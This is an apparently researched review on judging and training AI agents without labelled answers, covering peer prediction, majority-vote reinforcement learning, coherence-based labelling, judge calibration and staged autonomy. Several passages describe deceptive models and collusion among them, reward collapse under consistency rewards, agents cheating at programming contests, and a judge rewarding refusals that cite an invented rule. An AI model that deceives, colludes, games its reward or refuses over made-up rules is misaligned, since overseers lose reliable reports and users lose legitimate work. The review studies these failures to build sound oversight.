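Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they trained it to prefer answers with higher peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although Carol had only 135 million parameters and no extra training for the task. Using a 7-billion-parameter judge's ratings as the reward worked less well.

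Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. An ordinary judge did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when Carol was over 100 times smaller than the participants. They explain this by comparing Carol to a juror. A weak juror relies more on an informant's testimony than a capable juror, who can work out the answer alone, so a misleading informant does more damage and gets a much lower score.

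Qiu and colleagues tested whether the method just favours whatever most participants say by using models from different families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones. Small predicting models still did well. They found the same pattern with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of Carol. Across different pairings of Carol and participant, the honest version of a model outscored its deceptive version on between 44% and 81% of questions, where chance is 50%. The correlation between scores and correct answers was 0.19 with a Carol of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion, so the larger Carol tended to give higher scores to wrong answers. Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome are often low, but that doesn't explain the change of sign. Qiu and colleagues suggest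 choosing Carol by trying several models on a small set of tasks with known answers, which reintroduces the need for labels.

The correlation between average scores and average accuracy across topics also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A team working on a new task can't look up which of these subjects its task resembles.

The method can also fail when at least half the participants are deceptive. With four participants and a Carol of 7 billion parameters, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more participants were deceptive. A much smaller Carol produced better results, though they were mixed when three participants were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues describe collusion as an unsolved problem, but the method may also fail without it. If three of the institute's four models misread a new technique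 in the same way, their summaries will help to predict each other, and the correct summary may help very little.

The slides describe a related problem. If only Alice knows something, reporting it doesn't help Carol predict Bob, so the score gives Alice no reason to mention it. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group, so that Alice can't be sure she is the only one who knows, but they aren't satisfied with this solution. This problem is serious for a research institute, because a summary is most valuable when it reports a flaw that every other model missed.

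### The assumptions that replace labels

Each method replaces labels with an assumption, and a team without labels can check only part of it.

| Method | Assumption in place of labels | What a team can check without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from agreement | Judges err independently, and most do better than chance | Whether some of four or more judges share errors, but not whether all of them do |
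| Logical constraints | Certain answers can't both be true | Whether answers conflict, but not whether consistent answers are right |
| No-Data Algorithm | The marking scheme defines the truth, the verifier applies it correctly, and only a judge that knows the labels can pass | Whether judge and verifier apply the criteria in the same way |
| Peer prediction | Models share similar beliefs, enough of them are honest, and Carol suits the task | How well answers predict each other, but not whether they do so because they are true |

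All of these methods can fail when the models share a mistake. A shared mistake raises agreement, can satisfy a verifier that also makes it, and makes the models' answers easier to predict from each other. Using agreement as a training reward would then reinforce the mistake. Shared mistakes may be especially likely on a novel task, because the models have had little correct material to learn from and may rely on the same misleading analogy with an older field.

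The institute could look for shared errors by having its specialists check 100 random summaries on which the first two judges agree. In the earlier example, the specialists would find about one wrong verdict if the judges' errors were independent and about seven if the judges shared errors. But if the specialists instead checked 100 random summaries from the whole set, they could measure each judge's accuracy directly, to within about 6 percentage points for a judge that is right 90% of the time. The agreement formula would then add little.

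Comparing judges is more useful for deciding what the specialists should read. When judges disagree on a yes-or-no verdict, at least one of them is wrong, so those summaries are a good place to look for faults in the judges or their instructions. The specialists should also read a random sample of the summaries on which all the judges agree, because errors that every judge makes appear only there.

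## Consistency used as a training reward

The institute could also train its agent by rewarding it for giving consistent answers. If the agent reads a paper several times and usually gives the same answer, that answer is more likely to be right, so this reward might improve the agent without any labels. Several research teams have used a consistency score to steer training from the first step, with no observe-only period, and used answer keys to measure the effect.

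*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on unlabelled questions, usually those of the test it will be evaluated on. The model generates 64 answers to each question. A program treats the most common final answer as correct and gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it and 0 to the rest. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the 64 answers, and the cycle repeats with the updated model.

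### One question, two outcomes

The institute could do this with short questions, such as whether a paper reports a rise, a fall or no change in some quantity. Suppose the agent says "rise" 60% of the time, "fall" 30% and "no change" 10%. Over 64 tries, "rise" will almost always win the vote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out the effect of one round of training that runs to its optimum:

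new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. If the factor e^(1/β) is 2, the odds of "rise" go from 1.5 to 3, then to 6, and so on.

| Round | "Rise" | "Fall" | "No change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 18.8% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 85.7% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 98.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

If the paper reports a rise, the agent's accuracy on this question climbs from 60% to 98%. If it reports a fall, accuracy drops from 30% to 1.5%. The table and the reward are the same in both cases, so the institute couldn't tell them apart without knowing the answer. Each round of real training moves accuracy only part of the way, but in the same direction.

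Taking more votes doesn't help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two errors: the model may prefer a wrong answer, or a small sample may misrepresent its preference. For a question with two possible answers, m votes and a probability p of answering correctly,

chance that the vote misses the model's preferred answer ≤ e^(−2m(p − ½)²)

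This shrinks quickly as m grows, but it concerns only the second error. If the agent is right 40% of the time, a vote of 5 is wrong 68% of the time and a vote of 101 is wrong 98% of the time. Wang and colleagues' training method makes smaller changes where the vote is split, and it matched or beat the best rival in 24 of 30 settings. They don't claim to fix the first error, which they say nobody can generally detect without outside supervision.

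### Large gains on small tests

The original results were impressive. The table shows the percentage of questions that three models answered correctly before and after Zuo and colleagues trained them. The first three tests cover mathematics, and GPQA covers science.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
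| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

When Zuo and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with consistency as the reward, it did nearly as well on MATH-500 as when they trained it on the true answers. Models trained on consistency also beat the original model's majority vote, in one case by more than 20 points, so they did more than copy those votes.

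Some of the gain probably came from improvements in how the model wrote its answers. Before training, the smallest model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 questions but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones, so something besides the mathematics was lowering its score. It also wrote about 2,300 tokens on each of the easiest questions, not far below the limit of 3,072. After training, it wrote 624 tokens on each and solved 71.2% of them. On the hardest questions, its score rose by only 16.8 points.

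Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call a "lucky hit", but it seems incomplete. On AIME, the vote initially picked the right answer to only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct, because most wrong answers differed from the one the vote picked and so correctly received 0. But suppose 10 of the 64 answers to a question share one mistake, 4 are right and 50 are scattered errors. The 50 scattered errors correctly receive 0, which makes 78% of the rewards correct. The program rewards only the 10 answers with the shared mistake, however, so training strengthens that mistake.

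He and colleagues found that training on one problem can help with others. They trained a model on six problems, one at a time, using a related reward, for low uncertainty. The answer with the highest reward was mostly wrong on each problem, yet the model learned to solve two problems it hadn't trained on. This also suggests that the model picked up general habits, which don't depend on the majority being right.

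### Collapse in longer training

He and colleagues then used the majority-vote reward on a much larger set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, Qwen3-1.7B-Base did at least as well as it did with true answers. Then its accuracy on three outside tests fell while its reward kept rising. Changing the training settings mostly affected only when this happened. The most stable combination they found lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

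Other models behaved very differently. The table uses reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match the answer key.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Failed by step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reward accuracy near zero by step 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reward accuracy above 80% throughout |

He and colleagues explain the collapse as sharpening. They prove that if a question's majority answer never changes, the model ends up giving only that answer. If no majority changed, accuracy should level off at the share of questions on which the first majority was right. For reward accuracy to reach zero, the model must give the same wrong answer almost every time to almost every question, including those it once answered correctly, so some majorities must have changed. Some must also have changed in Zuo and colleagues' successful runs, because the trained models beat the original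 vote.

A likely reason is that one model answers all the questions, so it gets more reward for any habit that raises agreement across them. For example, an agent that answered "no change" for every paper would get a perfect score.

The effect of training set size fits this explanation. With 32 or 128 problems, training stayed stable for all 600 steps, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. He et al. also trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly every initial majority answer was wrong. The model learned those wrong answers, but its scores on two other tests still improved. They suggest that a model can memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour.

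This may be why the original experiments, which used small tests, went so well. The institute's agent writes more than 10,000 summaries a year, so the institute could rely on those results only if it trained on a small, fixed batch.

Newer methods try to avoid rewarding wrong majority answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict conditions and trains the model away from answers that are probably wrong. This should help when the vote is split, but not when the model is confidently wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with a software tool, which can reject a wrong answer even if it won the vote. The institute could use a program to check whether each number in a summary appears in the original paper, but no program can yet check whether the summary as a whole is sound.

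### Labels that predict each other

In 2025, Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looked for consistency across a whole dataset. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), comes from Anthropic and several other institutions. It searches for labels that a language model finds easy to predict from each other:

score = α × Σ log P(label | all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

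The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose the institute labels four summaries as sound or unsound, and the model assigns each label a probability of 0.9 given the other three. The logarithms of these probabilities sum to −0.42. Reversing one label might lower its probability to 0.1 and the others to 0.7, for a sum of −3.37, so the search would prefer the first set of labels.

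Labels are also easy to predict if they are all the same, just as an agent that always says "no change" always agrees with itself. The second term makes this harder by applying logical rules. When the task is to compare two answers, one such rule is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. On Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot answers, the search nearly always gave every example the same label without this rule.

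The search starts with about eight examples and gives them random labels. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks an example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely, given the others.
2. It looks for contradictions and changes labels to remove them.
3. It keeps the result if the score has risen. If the score has fallen by d, it keeps the result with probability e^(−d/T).

T falls over time, so the search accepts setbacks early, when they may help it escape a bad start, and rarely accepts them later.

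Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on true labels at judging truthfulness and mathematical solutions. On Alpaca, they did better than models trained on crowdworkers' labels. Wen and colleagues doubted results this good, so they removed the labels from the data file and ran the method again. One of them also reproduced the results with separate code.

ICM also did no better than guessing on a task designed to make it fail, in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun, and ICM can only bring out concepts the model already has. The institute's model probably has a concept of misreporting a number, but it may not have one of the standards of a young field. ICM also needs to fit many examples into the model's input at once, which would be difficult with whole papers.

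### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant. Claude 3 Haiku labelled 6,000 comparisons between answers, and a reward model trained on those labels then labelled the rest of a set of nearly 400,000. The final reward model scored 75.0% on the RewardBench benchmark, against 72.2% for one trained on human labels for the same kind of data. Wen and colleagues then used each reward model to train an assistant from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of head-to-head comparisons with the other.

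The reward model behind the public version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored those comparisons. Human judgements had probably shaped this separate, production-grade metric. The assistant's training needed no human labels, but the evidence that it worked came from an outside reference. That reference could be wrong too, just as Liu and colleagues' gold judge was when it gave full marks to refusals that cited an invented rule. Wen and colleagues report no comparison scored by people.

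Neither assistant was close to a finished product. The public version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training, won 92% of its comparisons with the assistant trained on human labels. Wen and colleagues still want people to check whether a model interprets its instructions as intended.

### When most raters are biased

Agreement between people can mislead an agent too. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that learns from several raters, each of whom reports the true reward plus a bias and some noise. If most raters share a bias, the action with the best average rating may not be the best action. Let Δ be the value lost each time the agent takes it. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that an agent that learns efficiently from the ratings will, over T actions, suffer

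total loss ≥ Δ × T − a term that grows only about as fast as √(T log T)

The loss therefore never levels off. A better learning algorithm would only settle on the wrong action sooner.

Their remedy uses a few fixed principles, called axioms, to decide which raters to trust. At random moments, usually one step in ten, a program compares each rating with the value that an axiom gives:

new weight = old weight × e^(−η × |rating − axiom value|)

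The constant η sets how quickly a rater's weight falls. The program rescales the weights so they add up to 1, and the agent learns from the weighted average of the ratings.

In one simulation, an agent crosses a grid and loses 50 points if it steps in lava. Four fifths of the raters report a loss of only 1 point for lava and also give 10 points for a worthless square called "candy". With η at 0.5, a gap of 49 points multiplies a rater's weight by about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. One step into the lava could therefore remove almost all of the biased raters' influence, including their influence on the reward for candy, even though the axiom doesn't mention candy.

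This works only if the raters who are wrong about the candy are also wrong about the lava, because they would have kept their influence if they had reported the lava honestly. Ghasemi and Crowley therefore assume that honest raters fit the axioms better than biased ones by some minimum margin.

Their main theorem covers raters who adapt to avoid detection. It assumes that the axiom value is right on average, with a typical error σ. An honest rater then differs from it by about σ, and a rater with bias δ differs by at least δ − σ. To keep their influence, biased raters need

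δ − σ ≤ σ, so δ ≤ 2σ

A bias that small can still matter when the choices are close, although Ghasemi and Crowley regard it as effectively harmless. If σ is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a bias of 0.2 remains, which is enough to rank the worse of two drafts first when their true scores differ by 0.1.

In a second simulation, four fifths of the raters penalised a one-legged robot for moving. An agent that averaged the ratings learned to stand still, while one trained with the new method learned to hop about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. In a third simulation, with ten possible actions, Dawid and Skene's method failed once most raters were biased. The new method still worked when 80% of them were biased, but failed when all of them were. The weights always add up to 1, so some raters get weight even if all of them fail the checks. The program would need a separate alarm for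 that case.

The robot result is weaker than it looks because the published settings list the true reward itself as the axiom signal. The result shows that occasional access to the ground truth can identify bad raters, which is useful but still requires labels. The institute could try a real axiom, such as the rule that every number in a summary must match the paper, and give less weight to judges that approve summaries that break the rule.

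### Calibration inside the loop

A judge's preferences can shape an agent that keeps learning from its verdicts. In *EPC* (2026), Zewen Liu calls this evaluator preference coupling. Liu's *Calibrating the Evaluator* (2026) tests whether calibration weakens it. The model itself doesn't change here. Instead, a program adjusts how often the agent uses each of 11 strategies, such as working step by step.

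In the standard version, the judge compares an answer written with the chosen strategy to one written with a fixed strategy. A win multiplies the chosen strategy's weight by 1.08 and a loss multiplies it by 0.96, so a strategy can gain weight while losing nearly two thirds of its comparisons. In the calibrated version, the judge gives a probability c that the strategy's answer is better, and the program adds 0.08 × (2c − 1) to the weight, so an uncertain verdict barely changes it.

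Liu trained the agent on one kind of task and then another, and measured how far its final weights differed from those of an agent trained only on the second kind. Over five runs, the calibrated version reduced this difference by 20% when text tasks came first and by 49% when visual tasks, described in words, came first. Giving wins and losses steps of equal size in the standard version reduced it by 14% and 21%, respectively.

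Several things make this weak evidence for calibration:

- Liu calibrated the judge's probabilities against its own yes-or-no verdicts, which can make a judge more consistent but not more accurate.
- The new rule also takes larger steps. If all 11 strategies start with equal weights of 0.09, a certain win adds 0.08 under the new rule and only 0.007 under the old one. Larger steps let later training overwrite earlier training, which could reduce the measured coupling even without calibration.
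- Liu did not measure whether the agent's answers improved.
- The paper names two different pairs of models for the same experiment and elsewhere gives the reduction as 23–31%.

### What could warn of a collapse

Monitoring the reward can't reveal a collapse, because the reward rises during one, as the small judges' scores did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The size of the majority isn't much more useful for this, since a large majority may still be wrong, although a narrow one does show that the vote might have gone the other way.

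Another candidate is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its choices widely and low when it is sure of them. In He and colleagues' experiments, entropy fell faster with the majority-vote reward than with true answers, but it fell with both. In two of Zuo and colleagues' failed runs, it stayed high throughout, so an alarm for low entropy would have missed those failures. Setting the alarm for high entropy instead would miss a collapse.

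Some rewards harm a model in ways a reader would soon notice. In experiments by He and colleagues, rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, and rewarding low entropy made the model repeat itself. Majority voting caused a slower decline without such obvious signs. A rule that stopped training when answers got shorter would also have ended one of Zuo and colleagues' best runs, in which answers to the easiest questions became 73% shorter as accuracy rose.

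The distance from the original model may be more useful. After 600 steps, the KL divergence was 0.057 in the stable run with 32 problems and about twice that in the run with 512, which collapsed. But these figures come from one small model, and a factor of two makes it hard to set a safe cut-off.

He and colleagues also propose a measure called the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Calculating reward accuracy requires an answer key, although they describe the measure as needing no true answers. It predicted which of seven models would gain most from ordinary training, using less than a fifth of the computation. This makes it useful for choosing a model, but it can't prevent a training run from failing, because the model has already collapsed by the time accuracy falls below 1%.

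The institute could try two other checks, though none of these studies tested them. It could save the agent's majority answers before training and ask the specialists to read the cases in which the majority later changed, since majorities change in both good runs and bad ones. It could also count how often the agent gives the same answer to different papers, which would show whether it had started always saying "no change". Neither check would catch an answer that was wrong at the start and stayed wrong.

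A small labelled test would be more reliable. The institute could set aside 100 questions whose answers the specialists have confirmed, and never train on them. That would be enough to reveal a large fall in accuracy. The Llama model had failed by step 40, so the institute would have to repeat the test every few steps.

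## Thresholds and judges carried over to new tasks

An institute that can't collect even 100 confirmed answers could use a reference from elsewhere. If specialists in an older field have already graded thousands of summaries, the institute could use those grades to set its judge's cut-off, then keep the same cut-off for the new field. It could also treat the verdicts of a larger, more expensive model as the reference. Two agent systems from 2026 used references like these on tasks that had answer keys, so we can see what the references missed.

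### A small model that decides only when it is confident

*Thinking Fast, Anywhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make agents cheaper to run. An agent often has to choose from a short list, for example when deciding whether a coat on a shopping site matches the customer's request. A large model can make the choice, but a model with 4 billion parameters does it more than 50 times faster. The small model gives each option a probability. If the highest probability reaches a threshold, the agent acts on that option. Otherwise, the large model decides.

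The threshold is the lowest one at which the small model's choices match the reference on at least 95% of the calibration decisions that reach it. Li and colleagues collected those decisions in two ways:

- **Cold start:** They used 153 examples from other kinds of work. This gave a threshold of 0.918, which they applied unchanged to every new task.
- **Warm start:** For each new task, the agent ran 50 practice episodes with the large model making every decision, while a log recorded the small model's probabilities.

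A large model also supplied the reference labels for the cold start. It labelled each example twice, with the options in opposite orders, and Li and colleagues kept only the examples where the two labels matched. This removes unclear decisions from the calibration set, but they still occur when the small model is in use.

The table shows the share of tasks completed (for shopping, a score out of 100). The brackets give the cost relative to an agent that reads the written instructions and uses the large model, here DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, throughout.

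| Who decides | Customer service | Household tasks | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, always | 83.2 (14%) | 96.3 (19%) | 66.9 (24%) |
| Small model above the warm-start threshold | 84.3 (9%) | 95.5 (12%) | 68.1 (14%) |
| Small model above the cold-start threshold | 83.2 (13%) | 95.5 (15%) | 67.9 (11%) |
| Small model, always | 84.3 (9%) | 40.3 (4%) | 66.3 (2%) |

Most of the saving, shown in the first row, comes from turning the written instructions into a program. The small model then cuts the remaining cost by roughly a third to two fifths.

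The household tasks show why the threshold matters. The agent searches rooms for objects, and the small model is poor at guessing where to look. Without a threshold, the agent completed 54 of 134 tasks, compared with 129 when the large model made every decision. With either threshold, it completed 128. When GPT-6 Sol served as the large model, the agent completed 126 tasks with the cold start and 129 with the large model alone.

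Neither threshold reliably produced the 95% agreement it was set for. With the warm-start threshold, the small model agreed with the large one on 92.7% of the customer-service decisions that passed, 92.4% of the household ones and only 84.3% of the shopping ones. The cold-start threshold was too strict for customer service, where it passed 40% of decisions and the models agreed on all of them, but too lax for shopping, where it passed 55% and the models disagreed on a fifth of those.

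### What agreement with a larger model measures

The warm start is an observe-only deployment with the large model's choices as the reference. It requires no labeling and can be short. The small model made almost the same share of decisions after a warm start of 20 episodes as after one of 50. Five episodes were too few, since its share on the shopping task then varied from 19% to 75%.

But the log measures only how well the small model imitates the large one. If the two disagree on a share d of decisions, then

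large model's accuracy − d ≤ small model's accuracy ≤ large model's accuracy + d

If the large model is right 80% of the time and the small model disagrees with it on 5% of decisions, the small model is right between 75% and 85% of the time. The log isn't enough to narrow this range or to establish the large model's accuracy.

If the large model misapplies a rule about refunds on gift cards, a small model that makes the same mistake is scored as correct, so the threshold lets it repeat the mistake. A small model that applies the rule correctly is scored as wrong, which raises the threshold and leaves more of these decisions to the large model. The shopping results also suggest that disagreement is a poor measure of error. The small model disagreed with the large one on about a sixth to a fifth of the decisions it took over, yet the final score was slightly higher. Li and colleagues could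 see this only because the benchmark scored the finished purchases.

Like any observe-only log, this one doesn't show what would have happened if the small model had made the choices. The agreement figures above also come from runs in which the large model decided everything, so the completed tasks are better evidence that the thresholds worked.

The institute could use a warm start to replace an expensive judge with a cheap one, provided the expensive judge had already earned its authority. If nobody had checked the expensive judge, a year of agreement between the two would not show that either was reliable.

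### Ten labelled tasks for judges an agent wrote itself

In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) start with no reference. The agent's own model reads the policies and tool descriptions for a job, such as serving an airline's customers, and writes one to three judges. One judge might check the final state of the database, and another might check whether the agent followed the policy. If the judges fail an attempt, the agent tries once more. It submits whichever attempt passes. If neither passes, it submits the first unless the second scores clearly higher.

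An expert who sets up such an agent could realistically grade about ten of its early tasks. Asgari and colleagues simulated this with ten answers from each benchmark's key, using six to revise the set of judges and four as a gate to check the revision. A judge "fires" when it fails an attempt, and the procedure drops any judge for which this difference is negative:

share of bad attempts it fires on − share of good attempts it fires on

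Suppose two of the six attempts were bad and four were good. A judge that flags one bad attempt and three good ones scores 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so the procedure drops it. If it had flagged both bad attempts, it would have scored +0.25, so a single verdict can decide whether the procedure keeps a judge. The sample may also contain no bad attempts to learn from. The agent completed about 83% of retail tasks, and at that rate about a third of samples of six would contain no failures.

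The procedure then tries combinations of the remaining judges and pass marks, and proposes the best one. It accepts the proposal only if agreement with the four gate labels rises and neither kind of mistake becomes more common.

The procedure accepted a proposal in one of five jobs, retail, where dropping a judge of policy compliance raised agreement from 66.7% to 83.3%. The airline proposal would have lowered agreement from 100% to 75%, so the procedure kept the original judges. In the other three jobs, the original judges already matched all four labels, so no proposal could have done better.

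The paper doesn't explain the retail figures, which are puzzling because agreement with four labels can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They would fit four and then five matches out of six. If they came from the six tasks used to choose the revision, they aren't an independent check.

### What four tasks can establish

Judges that agree with the labels on a share p of all attempts will match four random labels with probability p⁴:

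| True agreement | Chance of matching all four labels |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 90% | 66% |

By the formula used for Wu's monitor, a judge that matches four labels out of four could still have a true agreement rate of 47%. Later results confirmed that passing this gate was weak evidence of accuracy. The airline judges matched all four labels, but over five full runs they passed 39% of bad attempts and failed 26% of good ones. Given the agent's success rate, this means they agreed with the answer key on only about 70% of attempts. The telecom judges, which had also matched all four labels, agreed on about 80%.

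Four tasks are also too few to reject a proposal with any confidence. Judges that agree with the labels 90% of the time would still get at least one of four wrong about a third of the time, so the rejected airline proposal may have been an improvement. Keeping the old judges is still a sensible default with so little evidence, particularly when the alternative comes from a search over many combinations.

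Better judges may not improve the agent's results much. Removing a judge that fails good attempts mostly saves retries on tasks the agent had already done correctly. The judges also can't pick a correct attempt if the agent never makes one. In retail, always choosing the better attempt would have raised success from 84.2% to 88.5%.

Asgari and colleagues report a small gain from calibration. Over five repeats of 50 tasks, success rose from 82.4% to 84.4%, a net gain of five tasks out of 250, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.2 to 3.8 percentage points. But four of those five tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which the agent operates everyday apps, and calibration had not changed the judges there. A likelier cause is that the uncalibrated agent wrote new judges for each repeat, while the calibrated one reused a single set. The second attempt had a larger effect than the labels,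 since removing it in a separate experiment lowered success by 7.8 points.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) offers encouraging evidence that the institute could test a judge in an easy, well-understood field and still rely on it in a harder one. The researchers trained reward models on the easier levels of a mathematics benchmark and found them useful for ranking answers to the harder levels. But a judge that blocks summaries also needs a cut-off that means the same thing in the new field, and newer results suggest that cut-offs transfer less well.

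Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, tested this with judges that compare two chatbot answers. They ask for each comparison in both orders, average the probabilities, and accept the verdict only if the average is far enough from 50%. To keep mistakes to 10% of accepted verdicts, they choose the loosest threshold that satisfies

0.9 × wrong verdicts accepted − 0.1 × right verdicts accepted ≤ −1

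Ten accepted verdicts with no mistakes are just enough, and each mistake requires nine more correct verdicts. On new comparisons from the same benchmark, this rule kept the average error rate below 10% with only 50 labels. Badshah and colleagues then set the threshold on RewardBench, an easier benchmark, and used it on Chatbot Arena, which consists of users' own comparisons.

| Judge | Verdicts accepted on RewardBench | Errors among them | Verdicts accepted on Chatbot Arena | Errors among them |
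|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0% | 9.8% | 63.1% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.1% | 9.9% | 88.4% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.2% | 9.8% | 97.7% | 20.3% |

The largest of these three judges had the highest error rate after the move. It made so few mistakes on RewardBench that a threshold accepting nearly all its verdicts met the target, and on the harder benchmark that threshold rejected almost none. Thresholds moved from a harder benchmark to RewardBench were too strict, with error rates of 3.5% to 6.7% but many more rejected verdicts. An institute that has to borrow a threshold should therefore take it from a harder task, if it can tell which task is harder.

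Judging can also be harder on some kinds of material than on others. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested how well judges spot agents that cheat at contest programming. It reports that GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the unambiguous problems and had no known misses, but other researchers had found judges much less reliable on larger software projects. Dev and colleagues found that judges that were stable on yes-or-no safety questions were much less stable when they had to give graded scores.

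A judge's performance also depends on how its prompt is worded. In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), QwQ-32B checked solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems, and its F1 on one benchmark ranged from 40.1 to 65.4 out of 100 depending on how the prompt asked for the verdict. A calibration is therefore specific to a combination of judge, prompt and kind of task, and Lonkar's gate goes further by repeating the calibration for each proposed change.

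### Recognising a task outside the calibrated range

No method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels from it. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this with an example in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. Suppose all the new summaries look alike and get the same score, and either a quarter or three quarters of them are sound. The institute's unlabelled data is the same in both cases, so it must give the same probability in both, and that probability will be off by at least 0.25 in at least one of them.

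A program can still detect that the material has changed, but this is of little help. Afrin and Shihab moved calibrations between eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and summarising, testing 1,176 combinations of judge and tasks. In the typical case, a simple text classifier could tell the old task from the new one perfectly (AUROC 1.0). An alarm based on this classifier would go off for nearly every new task, including those where the old calibration still helped.

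The rate at which a judge's verdicts pass the threshold can mislead in the opposite way. In the *SCOPE* experiment, the 32-billion-parameter judge's error rate doubled, but its acceptance rate moved by only half a percentage point, which would not have looked unusual to someone watching the log.

A model's confidence is a better guide to individual decisions. On the household tasks, the decisions that passed Li and colleagues' threshold agreed with the large model 92.4% of the time, compared with 68.2% for an equal number chosen at random. This depended partly on training that discouraged extreme probabilities. With ordinary training, the small model was nearly certain even in unfamiliar situations. The threshold rose to 0.998, and average agreement in offline tests still fell from 97.7% to 92.4%. A confidence threshold also can't catch mistakes that the model makes with high confidence.

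Another cheap check is to have the judge solve the task itself. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) gave two judges three attempts at each of several programming tasks, costing about 3 pence for the smaller judge and 15 for the larger. On a task about time intervals, the smaller judge succeeded three times and the larger once. The larger judge had also praised a faulty program containing a version of its own misconception. Three attempts are very few. If two equally good judges had four successes between them, the smaller would have three of them one time in five. The check also needs tests that recognise a correct solution. The institute could adapt the check by asking its judge factual questions about a few papers that the specialists know well.

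Some changes are easy to detect if the original conditions were recorded. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the model, settings, tools, data, references and checking program for which a test result holds. It also keeps "unknown" and "not run" separate from "pass", so that a missing test can't count as a success. It treats the old agent as useful for comparison but as "neither ground truth nor a ceiling" for the new one. Such a record would show that the institute had changed its judge's model or prompt, but not that the papers had become harder to summarise.

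A few labels from the new task are therefore hard to replace, although they don't always help much. Afrin and Shihab compared corrections over 448 of their transfers. A correction borrowed from the old task with two fitted numbers, the kind Agnihotri and Kapoor used, made the judge's probabilities worse in 34% of transfers. A simpler correction with one number made them worse in 13% when borrowed, and in 9% when fitted to 16 labels from the new task. The difference between 13% and 9% is well within the uncertainty, so choosing the simpler correction mattered more than having the labels. The two-number correction probably transfers badly because it also carries over the old task's share of correct answers.

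Afrin and Shihab also built a test that can prove that a calibration carried over from another task has failed. The test is so conservative that, even with 1,024 labels from each task, it detected only 13% of the failures in their simulations.

The institute needs far fewer labels if it only checks whether a borrowed threshold still meets its target. Its specialists could read 50 random summaries from the new field whose verdicts passed the threshold. If 10% of those verdicts were wrong, as intended, the specialists would find nine or more mistakes only about 6% of the time. If the error rate had doubled to 20%, as it did for Qwen2.5-32B in *SCOPE*, they would find nine or more about 69% of the time.

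## Authority granted in steps and withdrawn automatically

The institute can use fifty labels to check whether a borrowed threshold still meets its target, but it can't learn from them or from an observe-only log what would happen if readers saw the judge's choices. It can learn about that by letting the judge choose the draft for a few papers a week and observing what follows. Several proposals from 2026 build on this idea by giving a system little authority at first, adding more when its record is good, and withdrawing authority automatically when the record gets worse.

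### Four levels for each skill

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes such a ladder for AI agents that learn from a particular professional. Each skill has its own level, so an agent might answer routine emails alone while a person still checks every report it writes.

| Level | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0, observe-only | Watch people work and form hypotheses, but produce nothing | Works through its inferences in dialogue |
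| L0, sandbox | Write isolated drafts | Reviews every draft before it takes effect |
| L1, draft | Produce work intended for use | Approves each output before it has outside effects |
| L2, autonomous | Do the work alone under continuous monitoring | Steps in only for exceptions |

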